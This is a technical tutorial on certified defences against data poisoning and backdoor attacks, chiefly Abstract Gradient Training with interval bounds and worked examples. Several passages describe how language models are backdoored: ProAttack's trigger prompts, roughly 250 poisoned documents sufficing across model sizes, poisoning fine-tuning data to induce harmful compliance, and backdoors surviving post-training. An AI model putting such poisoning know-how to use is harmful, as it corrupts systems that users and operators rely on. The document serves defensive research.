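# Certified defences against backdoor and targeted poisoning attacks by convex relaxation

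## Poisoning, backdoors and what a certificate proves

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, step by step until the model's answers fit a collection of examples. Anyone who can alter some of the examples can therefore alter the model without breaking into the computer that runs it. Training data often comes from web pages, product reviews, spam reports and other places where strangers can write. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that leaves the model working normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch of pixels, which makes the model fail in the way the attacker planned.

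Most defences look for traces of known attacks, so a new attack may get past them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including new ones, can do more than a stated amount of harm. Convex relaxation is one way to obtain such a proof. The set of models that an attacker could cause is too complex to compute, so the method replaces it with a larger, simpler set that contains it, then calculates a bound on how badly any model in the larger set can behave. If every model in the larger set behaves acceptably, so does every model that the attacker could cause.

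### Capabilities and goals

A proof about all attacks requires an exact definition of which attacks count. The definition covers what the attacker may do to the data and what the attacker wants from the model, which can vary independently.

Each training example pairs an input, such as an image, with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A *clean-label* attack changes only the inputs, while *label flipping* changes only the labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, give the example of an adversary who flags legitimate emails as spam and spam as harmless until the filter lets a particular email through. Other attackers change both inputs and labels, and the most powerful ones insert, remove or replace whole examples, where the new examples need not resemble the old ones. Insertion is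 often the realistic case because, as *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out, anyone with a user account can add a product review, but altering a stored review requires compromising the system first.

An *untargeted* attack aims to make the model less accurate in general. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a classifier in this way that labels IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They added poisoned reviews amounting to 3% of the data, which raised the error on new reviews from 12% to 23%, even though a filter had removed outliers before training.

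A *targeted* attack makes the model fail on chosen test inputs without altering those inputs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a network that classified images as dogs or fish. They trained its last layer on 1,800 images, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they searched for a change to a single training image that would flip the prediction, keeping the change so small that the training image stays the same when stored with 8-bit pixels. They succeeded for 335 of them (57%). With two altered training images per test image, they flipped 77% of the predictions, and with ten they flipped all but one.

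In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker can also alter the test input by adding the trigger. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes ProAttack, which targets language models that classify text. The attacker adds a particular prompt to some of the training texts from one class and an ordinary prompt to all the others. The labels stay correct and the wording stays natural, so a filter has little to detect. The model learns to associate the special prompt with that class, and then tends to assign any text containing the prompt to it. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on several benchmarks, in some cases with as few as six poisoned samples.

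Failure is defined by choosing, for each test input, a *safe set* S of acceptable predictions. Usually S holds only the correct answer, but Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that it can also reflect how harmful each error would be. For example, a vision system that mistakes a lane marking for a person does no great harm, but one that mistakes a person for a lane marking may kill someone. For backdoors one also needs the *trigger set* V(x), which contains every altered version of the test input x that the attacker may present. The attack succeeds on x if the model's prediction for any of these versions falls outside S.

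### The poisoning budget

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues write the attacker's capabilities as ⟨n, ε, p, ν, q⟩. The attacker may choose up to n training points and change the input of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν. The parameters p and q determine how the input and label distances are measured. If p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single entry, and if p = 2, it is the straight-line distance. If p or q is 0, the corresponding distance is the number of entries that differ.

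For greyscale images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the budget ⟨100, 0.02, ∞, 1, 0⟩ means that the attacker may choose up to 100 training images, lighten or darken each pixel in them by at most 0.02 (about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file), and change their labels. Label flipping is the case ε = 0, ν = 1, q = 0. The attacker cannot change the images but may change one entry of each label, and since a class label has only one entry, this allows a swap to any other class. Setting ν = 0 gives the clean-label attacker. Where the label is a quantity, such as a steering angle, ν is the largest amount by which the attacker may change it.

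All of these are *bounded* attacks. An *unbounded* attacker may replace the chosen points with anything, so only n of the five numbers still applies. A single arbitrary point can in some cases move a model as far as the attacker likes, so a certificate needs some other limit. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues limit how much any one example can move the parameters during training. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead require the replacements to lie in a bounded region, which may cover every valid input.

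The n in the budget is a count, not a percentage, and there is good evidence that the count is what matters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. While 100 documents were too few, 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For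 the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model, to make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. An attacker's job therefore does not get harder as data sets grow, whereas it would if the attack had to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

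Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models go through. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) finds that, with one of two poison designs, backdoors survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, roughly 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter case, so it is still unknown whether a 250-document backdoor would survive.

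### What a certificate states

Write D for the clean training set, T(D) for all the data sets that the budget allows the attacker to turn it into, and M(D′) for the model that results from training on D′. Let J measure the harm, for example the share of test inputs whose prediction falls outside the safe set. A certificate is a number B together with a proof that

max J(M(D′)) ≤ B, where D′ ranges over all of T(D).

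Trying an attack yields one value of J, which is only a lower bound on this maximum, since a better attack may yield a higher value. A certificate gives an upper bound that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

A certification method is *sound* if it never certifies something false, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. Suppose that the worst permitted poisoning would leave a classifier right on exactly 90% of its test inputs. A sound method may certify an accuracy of 82%, or of 0%, but never 91%. A sound and complete method certifies the full 90%. Certificates by convex relaxation are sound but generally incomplete, so a low certified accuracy can mean either that the model is fragile or that the calculation is loose. To find out which, one needs an attack that does about as much damage as the certificate allows, or an exact method, which so far works only for very small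 models.

The proofs assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its initial parameters, the training data and the order in which the data is used in training. Steinhardt and colleagues justify a similar assumption by the computer security principle that a system's security should not depend on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. The maximum above also runs over every permitted data set, including the one a perfectly informed attacker would choose, so any guarantee against that attacker also holds against less informed ones.

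To calculate how training changes the parameters, the certification method assumes a single training run, with fixed starting values and a fixed data order in which each poisoned example takes its original's position. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to a specific random seed, and that earlier relaxation methods rely on the same assumption. A network retrained with a different seed needs a new certificate.

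### From average loss to a single prediction

Theorists had long studied learning from corrupted data, but mostly for specific algorithms and how they behave as the amount of data grows. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a numerical guarantee for a given data set and defence. Their defender discards every training point too far from the centre of its class, then fits a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the input's features. Fitting means choosing the parameters θ that minimise the total loss, where loss is a penalty that is zero for a confidently correct answer and grows as the answer gets worse. The number of poisoned points the attacker may add is a fraction *a* of the number of clean points.

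The bound follows from the defender's own choice. Because the defender minimises the total loss over clean and poisoned points together, that total is no higher than it would be at any other θ one cares to try. And at that other θ, the poisoned points can add at most *a* times the worst loss that a point inside the filter can have. So for every θ,

loss after the attack ≤ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + *a* × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter).

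An algorithm then searches for the θ that minimises the right-hand side, and the worst points it finds along the way form a candidate attack. This bounds the training loss. Extending the bound to new data requires assuming that the data set is large enough for training and test loss to agree, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. The argument also requires the loss to be convex. In a neural network, training may stop at a poor solution, and an attacker could try to steer it there.

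With 30% poison added, the certified upper limit on test error was 7% for telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, and 10% for Dogfish, the set of dog and fish images that Koh and Liang had attacked. None of the researchers' attacks pushed the error above 4% on either data set. These figures are for a filter given the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error on the digits to 40%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes the method as an upper bound, specific to each data set, on the greatest test loss that an attacker can cause.

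Test loss is an average, though, and a ceiling on an average does not protect any one input. Among 600 test images, an error ceiling of 10% leaves room for 60 mistakes, and it does not matter to the bound which 60 they are. A targeted attacker needs one. The classifier of Koh and Liang began with 9 errors in 600, or 1.5%; after a successful attack on one chosen image, and with nothing else changed, it would make 10, or just under 1.7%. Any plausible ceiling on the average still holds, and the chosen image is wrong all the same. (That attack edited existing images and met no filter, so it does not contradict the certificate. The arithmetic, however, is the same for any classifier.)

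Rosenfeld and colleagues made this objection to the earlier certificates and proposed *pointwise* ones, which guarantee that a single prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a given number of training labels. They argue that for decisions about loans or parole, a guarantee for each individual matters more than one for the population. They work out their method for linear classifiers and label flips. Abstract Gradient Training gives pointwise guarantees for neural networks under a wider attack budget by tracking a lower and an upper limit on every parameter throughout training. The arithmetic of these limits is simple but has one serious weakness.

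### Interval arithmetic and repeated variables

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If an attacker can set a label to 0 or 1, the label's possible values form the set {0, 1}, which is not convex. The smallest convex relaxation of this set is the interval from 0 to 1, which also contains values the attacker cannot use, such as 0.5. Including these values never makes a certificate false, but may make it weaker.

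Interval bounds are the simplest convex relaxation. They give each number a lower and an upper limit but don't record how the numbers depend on one another. Calculating with them is easy. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. The difference runs from the first lower limit minus the second upper limit to the first upper limit minus the second lower limit. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For [1, 2] × [−1, 3], those products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the result is [−2, 6]. This result is exact because 2 × (−1) and 2 × 3 can both occur.

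If x lies in [0, 1], the true value of x − x is always 0, but the rule for subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This interval is sound because it contains 0, but it is far too wide, because the calculation allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. Geometrically, the pairs (x, x) form the diagonal of a square, and the interval bounds replace the diagonal with the whole square. When a quantity occurs more than once in a formula, interval arithmetic loses the link between its occurrences. We call this the *repeated-variable effect* (numerical analysts know it as the dependency problem). When every variable occurs only once, as in the product above, the bounds are exact.

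Training a model repeats variables constantly, because each step subtracts from a parameter θ a small multiple of the gradient (the slope of the loss at the current parameters), which itself depends on θ. Suppose that poisoning in earlier steps has left θ somewhere in [0, 1], that no more poison follows, that the gradient equals θ, and that the step size is 0.1. The true update is θ − 0.1θ = 0.9θ, which lies in [0, 0.9], so the range shrinks and the effect of the poisoning fades. Interval arithmetic instead gives [0, 1] − [0, 0.1] = [−0.1, 1], which is wider than the original range. Writing the update as 0.9θ from the start would avoid the error here, but the gradient of a neural network with many layers can't be simplified this way. After ten steps, the true range is 0.35 wide and the interval is 2.6 wide. After a hundred, the true range has a width close to zero, while the interval is nearly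 14,000 wide.

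## Abstract Gradient Training: enclosing every model an attacker could cause

Abstract Gradient Training uses interval arithmetic to keep a lower and an upper limit on every parameter of a neural network throughout training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. At every training step, the method moves these limits far enough that no permitted poisoning can push a parameter past them. The final limits therefore enclose every model that the attacker could have caused.

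### From data sets to parameters

Write [θL, θU] for the parameter interval, that is, the list of lower limits and the list of upper limits. The interval is *valid* if training on any data set D′ in T(D) gives a model whose parameters all lie within their limits. Theorem 3.2 of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues states that, for a valid interval and any measure of harm J,

max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D) ≤ max J(θ) over all θ in [θL, θU].

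The proof is that the model trained on the most harmful permitted data set lies in the interval, so the maximum harm over the interval is at least as large as the harm done by that model.

Nobody can compute the left-hand side by trying every case, because there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 points out of 10,000, each choice allows infinitely many alterations, and each alteration needs its own training run. The right-hand side involves no training data. It measures the worst behaviour of a network when each of its weights may lie anywhere between two known limits. Researchers had already found efficient ways to bound this for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. These techniques give an upper bound on the right-hand maximum, which is enough for a certificate.

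The interval also doesn't depend on J, so after training a defender can use the same interval to bound the average loss, check single predictions or test for backdoors.

When J is an average over many test inputs, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues relax the problem again by bounding the harm on each input separately and averaging the bounds. This average may be higher than any attack could achieve, because the worst model may differ from one input to the next and an attacker can cause only one model. In return, each test input gets its own guarantee, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had wanted from a certificate.

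A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For a single input, interval arithmetic gives lower and upper limits on each score that hold for every model in the parameter interval. If the lower limit for one class is above the upper limits for all the others, every model in the interval predicts that class. If several classes remain possible, the certificate still holds as long as they all belong to the safe set S. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up to the first paper, calls a prediction *certified stable* if it is the same for every model in the interval, and *certified correct* if it is also the right answer. For a backdoor certificate, the limits on the scores must also hold for every input in the trigger set V(x).

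### Gradients with uncertain weights

Training usually handles the data in batches of b examples. It computes the gradient of the loss for each example, averages the b gradients, and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ − α × (average gradient),

where α is the step size. Algorithm 1 in the paper runs this update as usual and computes an interval version beside it. Both limits start at the initial parameters, which the attacker cannot influence, so the interval has no width at first.

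In the first batch, poison can affect training only through the altered examples. Later batches may also contain altered examples, and by then earlier poison may have changed the parameters. The interval version has to account for both effects.

It begins with the forward pass, in which the network computes its output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the interval version, each input number x becomes [x − ε, x + ε] if the attacker may alter the example, and each weight and bias becomes its current interval. The layer then multiplies and adds these using the rules for intervals. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the range of its outputs.

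A network with one hidden neuron and two weights computes f(x) = v × ReLU(wx), and one of its training examples has x = 1 and y = 1. If earlier poisoning has left w somewhere in [0.4, 0.6] and v in [0.9, 1.1], then the hidden neuron's output h lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the network's output lies in [0.36, 0.66].

The slope of the squared loss (f − y)² with respect to the output f is 2(f − y), which here lies in [−1.28, −0.68]. If the attacker may also move the label by up to ν, the interval grows by 2ν at each end.

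The backward pass carries this slope through the layers to find the gradient for each weight. The gradient for v is 2(f − y) × h, so its interval is [−1.28, −0.68] × [0.4, 0.6] = [−0.768, −0.272]. The gradient for w is 2(f − y) × v × x, multiplied by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Here the ReLU's input is positive throughout its interval, so the result is [−1.408, −0.612]. If that interval had included zero, the ReLU's slope would have needed the interval [0, 1].

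All these intervals are sound but too wide. The gradient for v is 2(vh − 1) × h, whose true range is about [−0.556, −0.408], less than a third as wide as the computed one. The computed lower limit of −0.768 requires h to be 0.4 in the forward pass and 0.6 in the backward pass. This is the repeated-variable effect within a single gradient. Deep networks have many such repetitions, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

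The intervals also can't represent the shape of some budgets. If the budget limits how far an input may move in straight-line distance (p = 2), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues replace it with the weaker condition that no single entry moves by more than ε. For an image of 784 pixels, the resulting box contains images up to 28ε from the original (√784 = 28). The certificate therefore covers a much stronger attacker than the budget describes.

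### Adding up the batch

The attacker may alter at most n of the b examples in a batch. If the calculation gave every example the wide limits of an altered one, it would in effect assume that the attacker had poisoned the whole batch. Algorithm 1 therefore computes two pairs of limits for the gradient of each example i:

- δL and δU, which hold if the attacker leaves example i alone but may have moved the parameters earlier;
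- δ̃L and δ̃U, which hold if the attacker may also alter example i within the budget.

The difference δ̃U − δU is the most that altering this example can add to the upper limit. To bound the whole batch from above, the algorithm adds up the upper limits for unaltered examples and then adds the n largest differences. Theorem 3.4 gives the limits on the average gradient Δ as

ΔU = (1/b) × (sum of all δU + SEMaxₙ{δ̃U − δU}),

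ΔL = (1/b) × (sum of all δL + SEMinₙ{δ̃L − δL}).

SEMaxₙ takes the sum of the n largest values separately for each parameter, and SEMinₙ does the same with the n smallest.

Because SEMaxₙ selects the n worst examples separately for each parameter, its bound can be larger than any real attacker could achieve. Suppose that a model has two parameters, A and B, and that an attacker can alter only one of three examples (n = 1). Altering the first could add 5 to the gradient sum for A and 0 to the sum for B, written (5, 0). The second could add (1, 1), and the third (0, 4). SEMax₁ gives (5, 4), which would require altering both the first and the third example. In a network with thousands of parameters, the n worst examples for one parameter will rarely be the n worst for all the others. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues accept this looseness because treating each parameter separately makes the calculation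 fast.

The last step updates the interval:

θL ← θL − α × ΔU,

θU ← θU − α × ΔL.

The update pairs the lower parameter limit with the upper gradient limit, and vice versa, because the lowest new value comes from the lowest old value and the largest subtraction. By Theorem 3.3, the interval stays valid throughout training. The proof is by induction. The starting interval is valid because it contains only the initial parameters. If the interval is valid before a step, then every model the attacker could have caused has parameters within [θL, θU] and an average gradient within [ΔL, ΔU], so its new parameters lie within the new limits. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues prove this for plain gradient descent but say that the framework also covers other gradient-based training methods, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

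### Two steps by hand

A model with one parameter shows how fast the interval grows. Let f(x) = θx with squared loss, and let every batch contain the same four training points, each with x = 1 and y = 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and at each step the attacker may change one label by up to 0.5. The gradient for an unaltered point is 2(θ − 1).

At the first step θ is exactly 0, so each unaltered gradient is −2 and the four add up to −8. Moving one label to 0.5 or 1.5 changes that point's gradient to −1 or −3, so the sum lies between −9 and −7 and the average between −2.25 and −1.75. After the update, θ lies in [0.175, 0.225]. This is exact, because the attacker can reach both ends. (With the wide limits for all four points, the interval would have been [0.1, 0.3].)

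At the second step, the unaltered gradient 2(θ − 1) lies between −1.65 and −1.55. One altered label again shifts the sum by up to 1 either way, so the average lies between (−6.6 − 1)/4 = −1.9 and (−6.2 + 1)/4 = −1.3. The method therefore bounds the new θ between 0.175 + 0.13 = 0.305 and 0.225 + 0.19 = 0.415.

The true range is smaller. Writing the update out as a single formula gives

θ − 0.1 × 2(θ − 1) ± 0.025 = 0.8θ + 0.2 ± 0.025,

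and for θ between 0.175 and 0.225 this runs from 0.315 to 0.405. The difference comes from the repeated-variable effect, since θ occurs twice in the update, once as the old value and once inside the gradient. To get the lower limit of 0.305, the method starts from θ = 0.175 but subtracts the gradient of a model with θ = 0.225, and no model has both values.

The discrepancy grows with every step. If w is the width of the interval before a step, the computed width afterwards is 1.2w + 0.05, while the true width is 0.8w + 0.05. The 0.05 in both is the effect of new poison. As in the earlier example without new poison, real training shrinks the existing differences between possible models, but interval arithmetic enlarges them. After 20 steps the computed width is about 9.3 and the true width about 0.25.

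An attacker can reach the full true width by moving the same label in the same direction at every step, which is the same as changing the data set once, before training. The method allows a new choice of label at each step, but this does not increase the true width in this example, so the whole gap comes from the interval arithmetic.

Suppose a prediction at x = 1 counts as acceptable if it is within 0.1 of the unpoisoned model's prediction. No permitted attack can break this condition during the first seven steps, but the method can certify it only for the first three. A model trained for five steps would therefore be safe against every permitted attack, but the method could not certify it.

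Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues measured the looseness on a slightly larger problem, a classifier with ten parameters trained for 14 steps on 128 points, where the attacker could flip one label. The widths of the ten parameter intervals summed to 339.7 with plain intervals and 15.3 with an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, so the plain total was about 22 times as large as necessary.

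No exact answer is available for larger networks, so Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared their intervals with the results of attacks. On a network that predicts household electricity use, they altered 2,000 training inputs per batch by up to 0.02, choosing the changes to push particular parameters in particular directions. The poisoned parameters stayed close to their unpoisoned values, well inside the computed limits. A better attack might have moved them further, so loose intervals may not explain the whole gap, but given the ten-parameter result, they probably explain much of it.

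### CROWN with interval weights

Plain intervals lose the connection between neurons that depend on the same input. CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for networks with fixed weights, keeps part of this connection. For each neuron, it encloses the activation function between two straight lines. For example, if the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the upper line can run from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the lower line can stay at 0. CROWN then starts at one of the network's outputs and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines, until it has bounded the output by a linear formula in the network's inputs. Terms that contain the same input can cancel in this formula before the inputs are replaced by their intervals.

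The choice of line depends on the sign of the neuron's influence on the output. An upper bound uses the upper line for a neuron with positive influence and the lower line for one with negative influence. Once poisoning has turned the weights into intervals, the sign may be unknown, since an influence somewhere in [−0.1, 0.2] could have either sign. The extension by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues then replaces the lines for that neuron with constant limits on its value. As the parameter intervals widen during training, this should happen to more neurons, and the advantage over plain intervals should shrink.

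For fixed weights, working backwards usually pays. With interval weights it can backfire, as two tiny networks show (leaving out the activation functions):

- Let the input x lie in [0, 1], let two hidden neurons both copy x, and let the output be the first minus the second. Plain intervals, which work forwards, give [−1, 1], as they did for x − x earlier. Working backwards combines the weights first, finds that x has a total weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and gives the correct output of 0.
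- Let the inputs be fixed at 1 and −1, let one hidden neuron add them, and let the output be the hidden value times an uncertain weight in [0, 1]. Working forwards, the hidden value is 0 and so is the output, which is correct. Working backwards gives each input its own total weight in [0, 1], and the output becomes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The repeated variable is the input in the first network and the weight in the second. The better order depends on where the uncertainty lies. Both results are sound, so the true value lies in both intervals, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compute both and keep their intersection. In their tests on the electricity data, CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, while plain intervals could do better for shallow, wide ones.

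Abstract Gradient Training uses only plain intervals for the backward pass. CROWN could in principle handle both passes in one calculation, but its linear bounds fit the gradient of the loss poorly. Classifiers often use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, and linear bounds on softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

### Replaced examples and gradient clipping

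No finite interval can contain every model that an unbounded attacker could cause. In the four-point example, replacing one label with 1,000,000 would move θ to about 50,000 in a single step, and a larger label would move it further.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues solve this by *clipping* the gradients. Before averaging, training cuts off every entry of every example's gradient at −κ and κ, where κ is a positive number chosen in advance. An inserted example can then add at most κ to the gradient sum for any parameter, or subtract at most κ from it, however extreme its contents are. If the attacker may replace up to n examples in the batch, Theorem D.1 gives

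ΔU = (1/b) × (SEMax₍b−n₎{δU} + nκ),

ΔL = (1/b) × (SEMin₍b−n₎{δL} − nκ),

where δL and δU are now limits on the clipped gradient of each original example. For the upper limit, the attacker's best move would be to delete the n examples with the smallest gradients and insert n new ones with gradient κ. The formula does this for each parameter separately, so it has the same looseness as the one for bounded attacks.

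In the four-point example with n = 1 and κ = 2, clipping leaves the original gradients of −2 unchanged. The average gradient lies between (−6 − 2)/4 = −2 and (−6 + 2)/4 = −1, so after one step θ lies in [0.1, 0.2]. With κ = 1, every original gradient becomes −1 and θ lies in [0.05, 0.1]. In this example, halving κ limits the attacker to an interval half as wide, but it also halves the step that unpoisoned training takes, which moves θ from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0.2.

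Clipping changes the training procedure, so the certificate applies only to a model trained with it. Certifying against bounded attacks does not require clipping. Engineers already clip gradients in private training to limit how much a model reveals about any one person's data. They usually shorten the whole gradient when it is too long, but Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues clip each entry separately because this suits interval arithmetic better.

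Clipping is needed only because the attacker can insert examples. If the attacker can delete up to n examples but add none, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues bound the average gradient above by the average of the b − n largest upper limits and below by the average of the b − n smallest lower limits, without using κ. In the four-point example, deleting one point does not affect the first step, since the other three have the same gradient, and the method correctly gives θ = 0.2. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using this version when people ask for their data to be deleted. If a prediction is certified stable under the removal of n examples, the operator can keep using it after up to n deletion requests, because retraining without those examples would not change it.

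### Conditions on the training run

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues assume not only the fixed data order and starting values described earlier, but also that the attacker cannot influence the hyperparameters, settings such as the step size, batch size and number of steps. Engineers can easily break this last assumption by accident, because they often try several step sizes and keep the one that works best. If they compare step sizes on data that an attacker may have altered, the attacker has some influence over the choice. Taking the worst examples from the whole data set at every step, instead of from the current batch, removes the need to assume a fixed data order, but makes the intervals grow faster.

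The budget n applies to each batch. The algorithm does not track which examples the attacker has already altered, so it allows n new ones in every batch. The result also holds for an attacker who may alter n examples in the whole data set, since no batch can then contain more than n altered examples, but it is often much too conservative. The electricity data has about two million examples, so one pass in batches of 10,000 takes about 200 steps. With n = 100, the calculation allows for roughly 20,000 altered examples in total, but the guarantee for the whole data set covers only 100, because the attacker might place all of the altered examples in the same batch.

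Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues point out that the guarantee can cover more altered examples if the attacker is weaker. If the attacker does not know the data order and the poison is spread evenly at random, one can calculate how likely it is that some batch contains more than n altered examples. In the electricity data, 10,000 altered examples would average about 49 per batch, and a batch with more than 100 would be very unlikely. The guarantee would then cover 10,000 examples instead of 100, but it would hold only with high probability.

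Useful certificates also tend to require large batches and short training. If the four-point example had 400 points and still one altered label per step, the new poison would add 0.0005 to the width at each step instead of 0.05, and the computed width after 20 steps would be 0.093 instead of 9.3. But each step would still multiply the existing width by 1.2, and after 40 steps the width would be 3.7. A larger batch makes the interval start smaller without slowing its growth, so it allows only a limited number of extra steps.

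The experiments reflect this. To classify handwritten digits, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues trained a model for three passes through the data with all 60,000 training images in each batch, which makes three parameter updates. A single pass with batches of 100 would have taken 600 updates. They trained the electricity model for one pass and fine-tuned two other models for two passes each, with batches of 6,000 for retinal scans and 10,000 for steering a car.

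The loss function also affects how tight the bounds are. Classifiers with several classes usually use cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others. If there are ten classes and every score may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each class a probability between about 0.015 and 0.45. The ten upper limits add up to 4.5, although real probabilities always add up to 1. Label flipping loosens the bounds in the same way, because it turns each entry of y into the interval [0, 1], which allows impossible labels such as ten 1s at once. With two classes, or with a numerical target, interval arithmetic has fewer connections between quantities to ignore. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues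 accordingly report weaker guarantees for problems with several classes than for regression or yes-or-no classification. If the attacker can swap labels only between certain classes, widening only the entries of y for those classes gives tighter bounds.

### Running time

Interval arithmetic needs at most about four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, so with plain intervals the cost of certification grows with the size of the network at the same rate as the cost of training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues timed both on a server with two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors:

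| Task | Certified training, seconds per step | Ordinary training, seconds per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering a car | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

They report that Abstract Gradient Training typically takes less than twice as long as standard training. This holds for the digits and the steering task, and the electricity model is just above that limit, but the retinal scans took almost ten times as long. They don't explain the exception. It also exceeds the factor of four for plain intervals, possibly because they compute the CROWN bounds as well, which require more computation. For a network with m layers of k neurons each and k outputs, the computation per example grows in proportion to mk² for plain intervals and m²k³ for CROWN. Doubling the width of every layer therefore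 multiplies the computation by about four for plain intervals and about eight for CROWN.

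## Retinal scans: bounding the success rate of a backdoor

A parameter interval bounds the effect of poisoning on a model's weights, but someone who wants to use the model needs to know how often an attack could make it fail. In an appendix, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues use the interval to bound this rate for both targeted and backdoor attacks. They then compute the bound for a network that detects disease in retinal scans.

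### The attacker's two objectives

Let x₁ to xₖ be the test inputs, and write f(θ, x) for the prediction that a model with parameters θ makes for the input x. As before, M(D′) is the model that results from training on D′. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and ∉ means "is not in". A targeted attacker wants as many predictions as possible to fall outside the safe set, so the best possible attack achieves

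max over D′ in T(D) of (1/k) Σᵢ 1{f(M(D′), xᵢ) ∉ S}.

A backdoor attacker may also replace each test input with an altered version x* from the trigger set and achieves

max over D′ in T(D) of (1/k) Σᵢ 1{f(M(D′), x*) ∉ S for some x* in V(xᵢ)}.

The backdoor and targeted formulas differ only in V(x). If V(x) contains only x, the two formulas are the same. If it also contains other inputs, the attacker has more ways to succeed, so certified backdoor accuracy cannot exceed certified accuracy under the same poisoning budget.

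A clinic that worries mainly about missed disease could let S contain only "abnormal" for scans of diseased eyes and both answers for scans of healthy ones. The maximum would then count only missed disease. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues report accuracy, which counts a false alarm as much as a missed disease. For a model that predicts a steering angle, S would be a range of angles.

In the backdoor formula, the attacker poisons the data, looks at the trained model, and then picks the most damaging member of V(x) separately for each test input. Real backdoors usually use the same trigger for all inputs, which is a weaker attack and allows other certificates.

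### From data sets to possible predictions

The derivation replaces each maximum with a series of simpler quantities, each at least as large as the one before. Each replacement gives the modelled attacker some freedom that no real attacker has.

For example, a very small classifier might take a single number x, compute the score wx + b, and output "positive" if the score is above 0. Training on clean data gives w = 1 and b = −0.5, so the model outputs "positive" for every x above 0.5. Suppose that, according to Abstract Gradient Training, poisoning can move w anywhere in [0.8, 1.2] and b anywhere in [−0.6, −0.4].

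The derivation first replaces the maximum over data sets with a maximum over the parameter interval. This lets the attacker combine any permitted w with any permitted b, even if no data set produces that pair. Suppose poisoning always moved the two together so that b = −w/2. Every model the attacker could cause would then still switch from "negative" to "positive" at 0.5, and the attack would achieve nothing. But the interval also contains w = 0.8 with b = −0.6, a model that switches at 0.75 and gets a positive example at 0.6 wrong.

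**A different model for every test input.** The next replacement moves the maximum inside the average:

max over θ of (1/k) Σᵢ 1{f(θ, xᵢ) ∉ S} ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ max over θ of 1{f(θ, xᵢ) ∉ S}.

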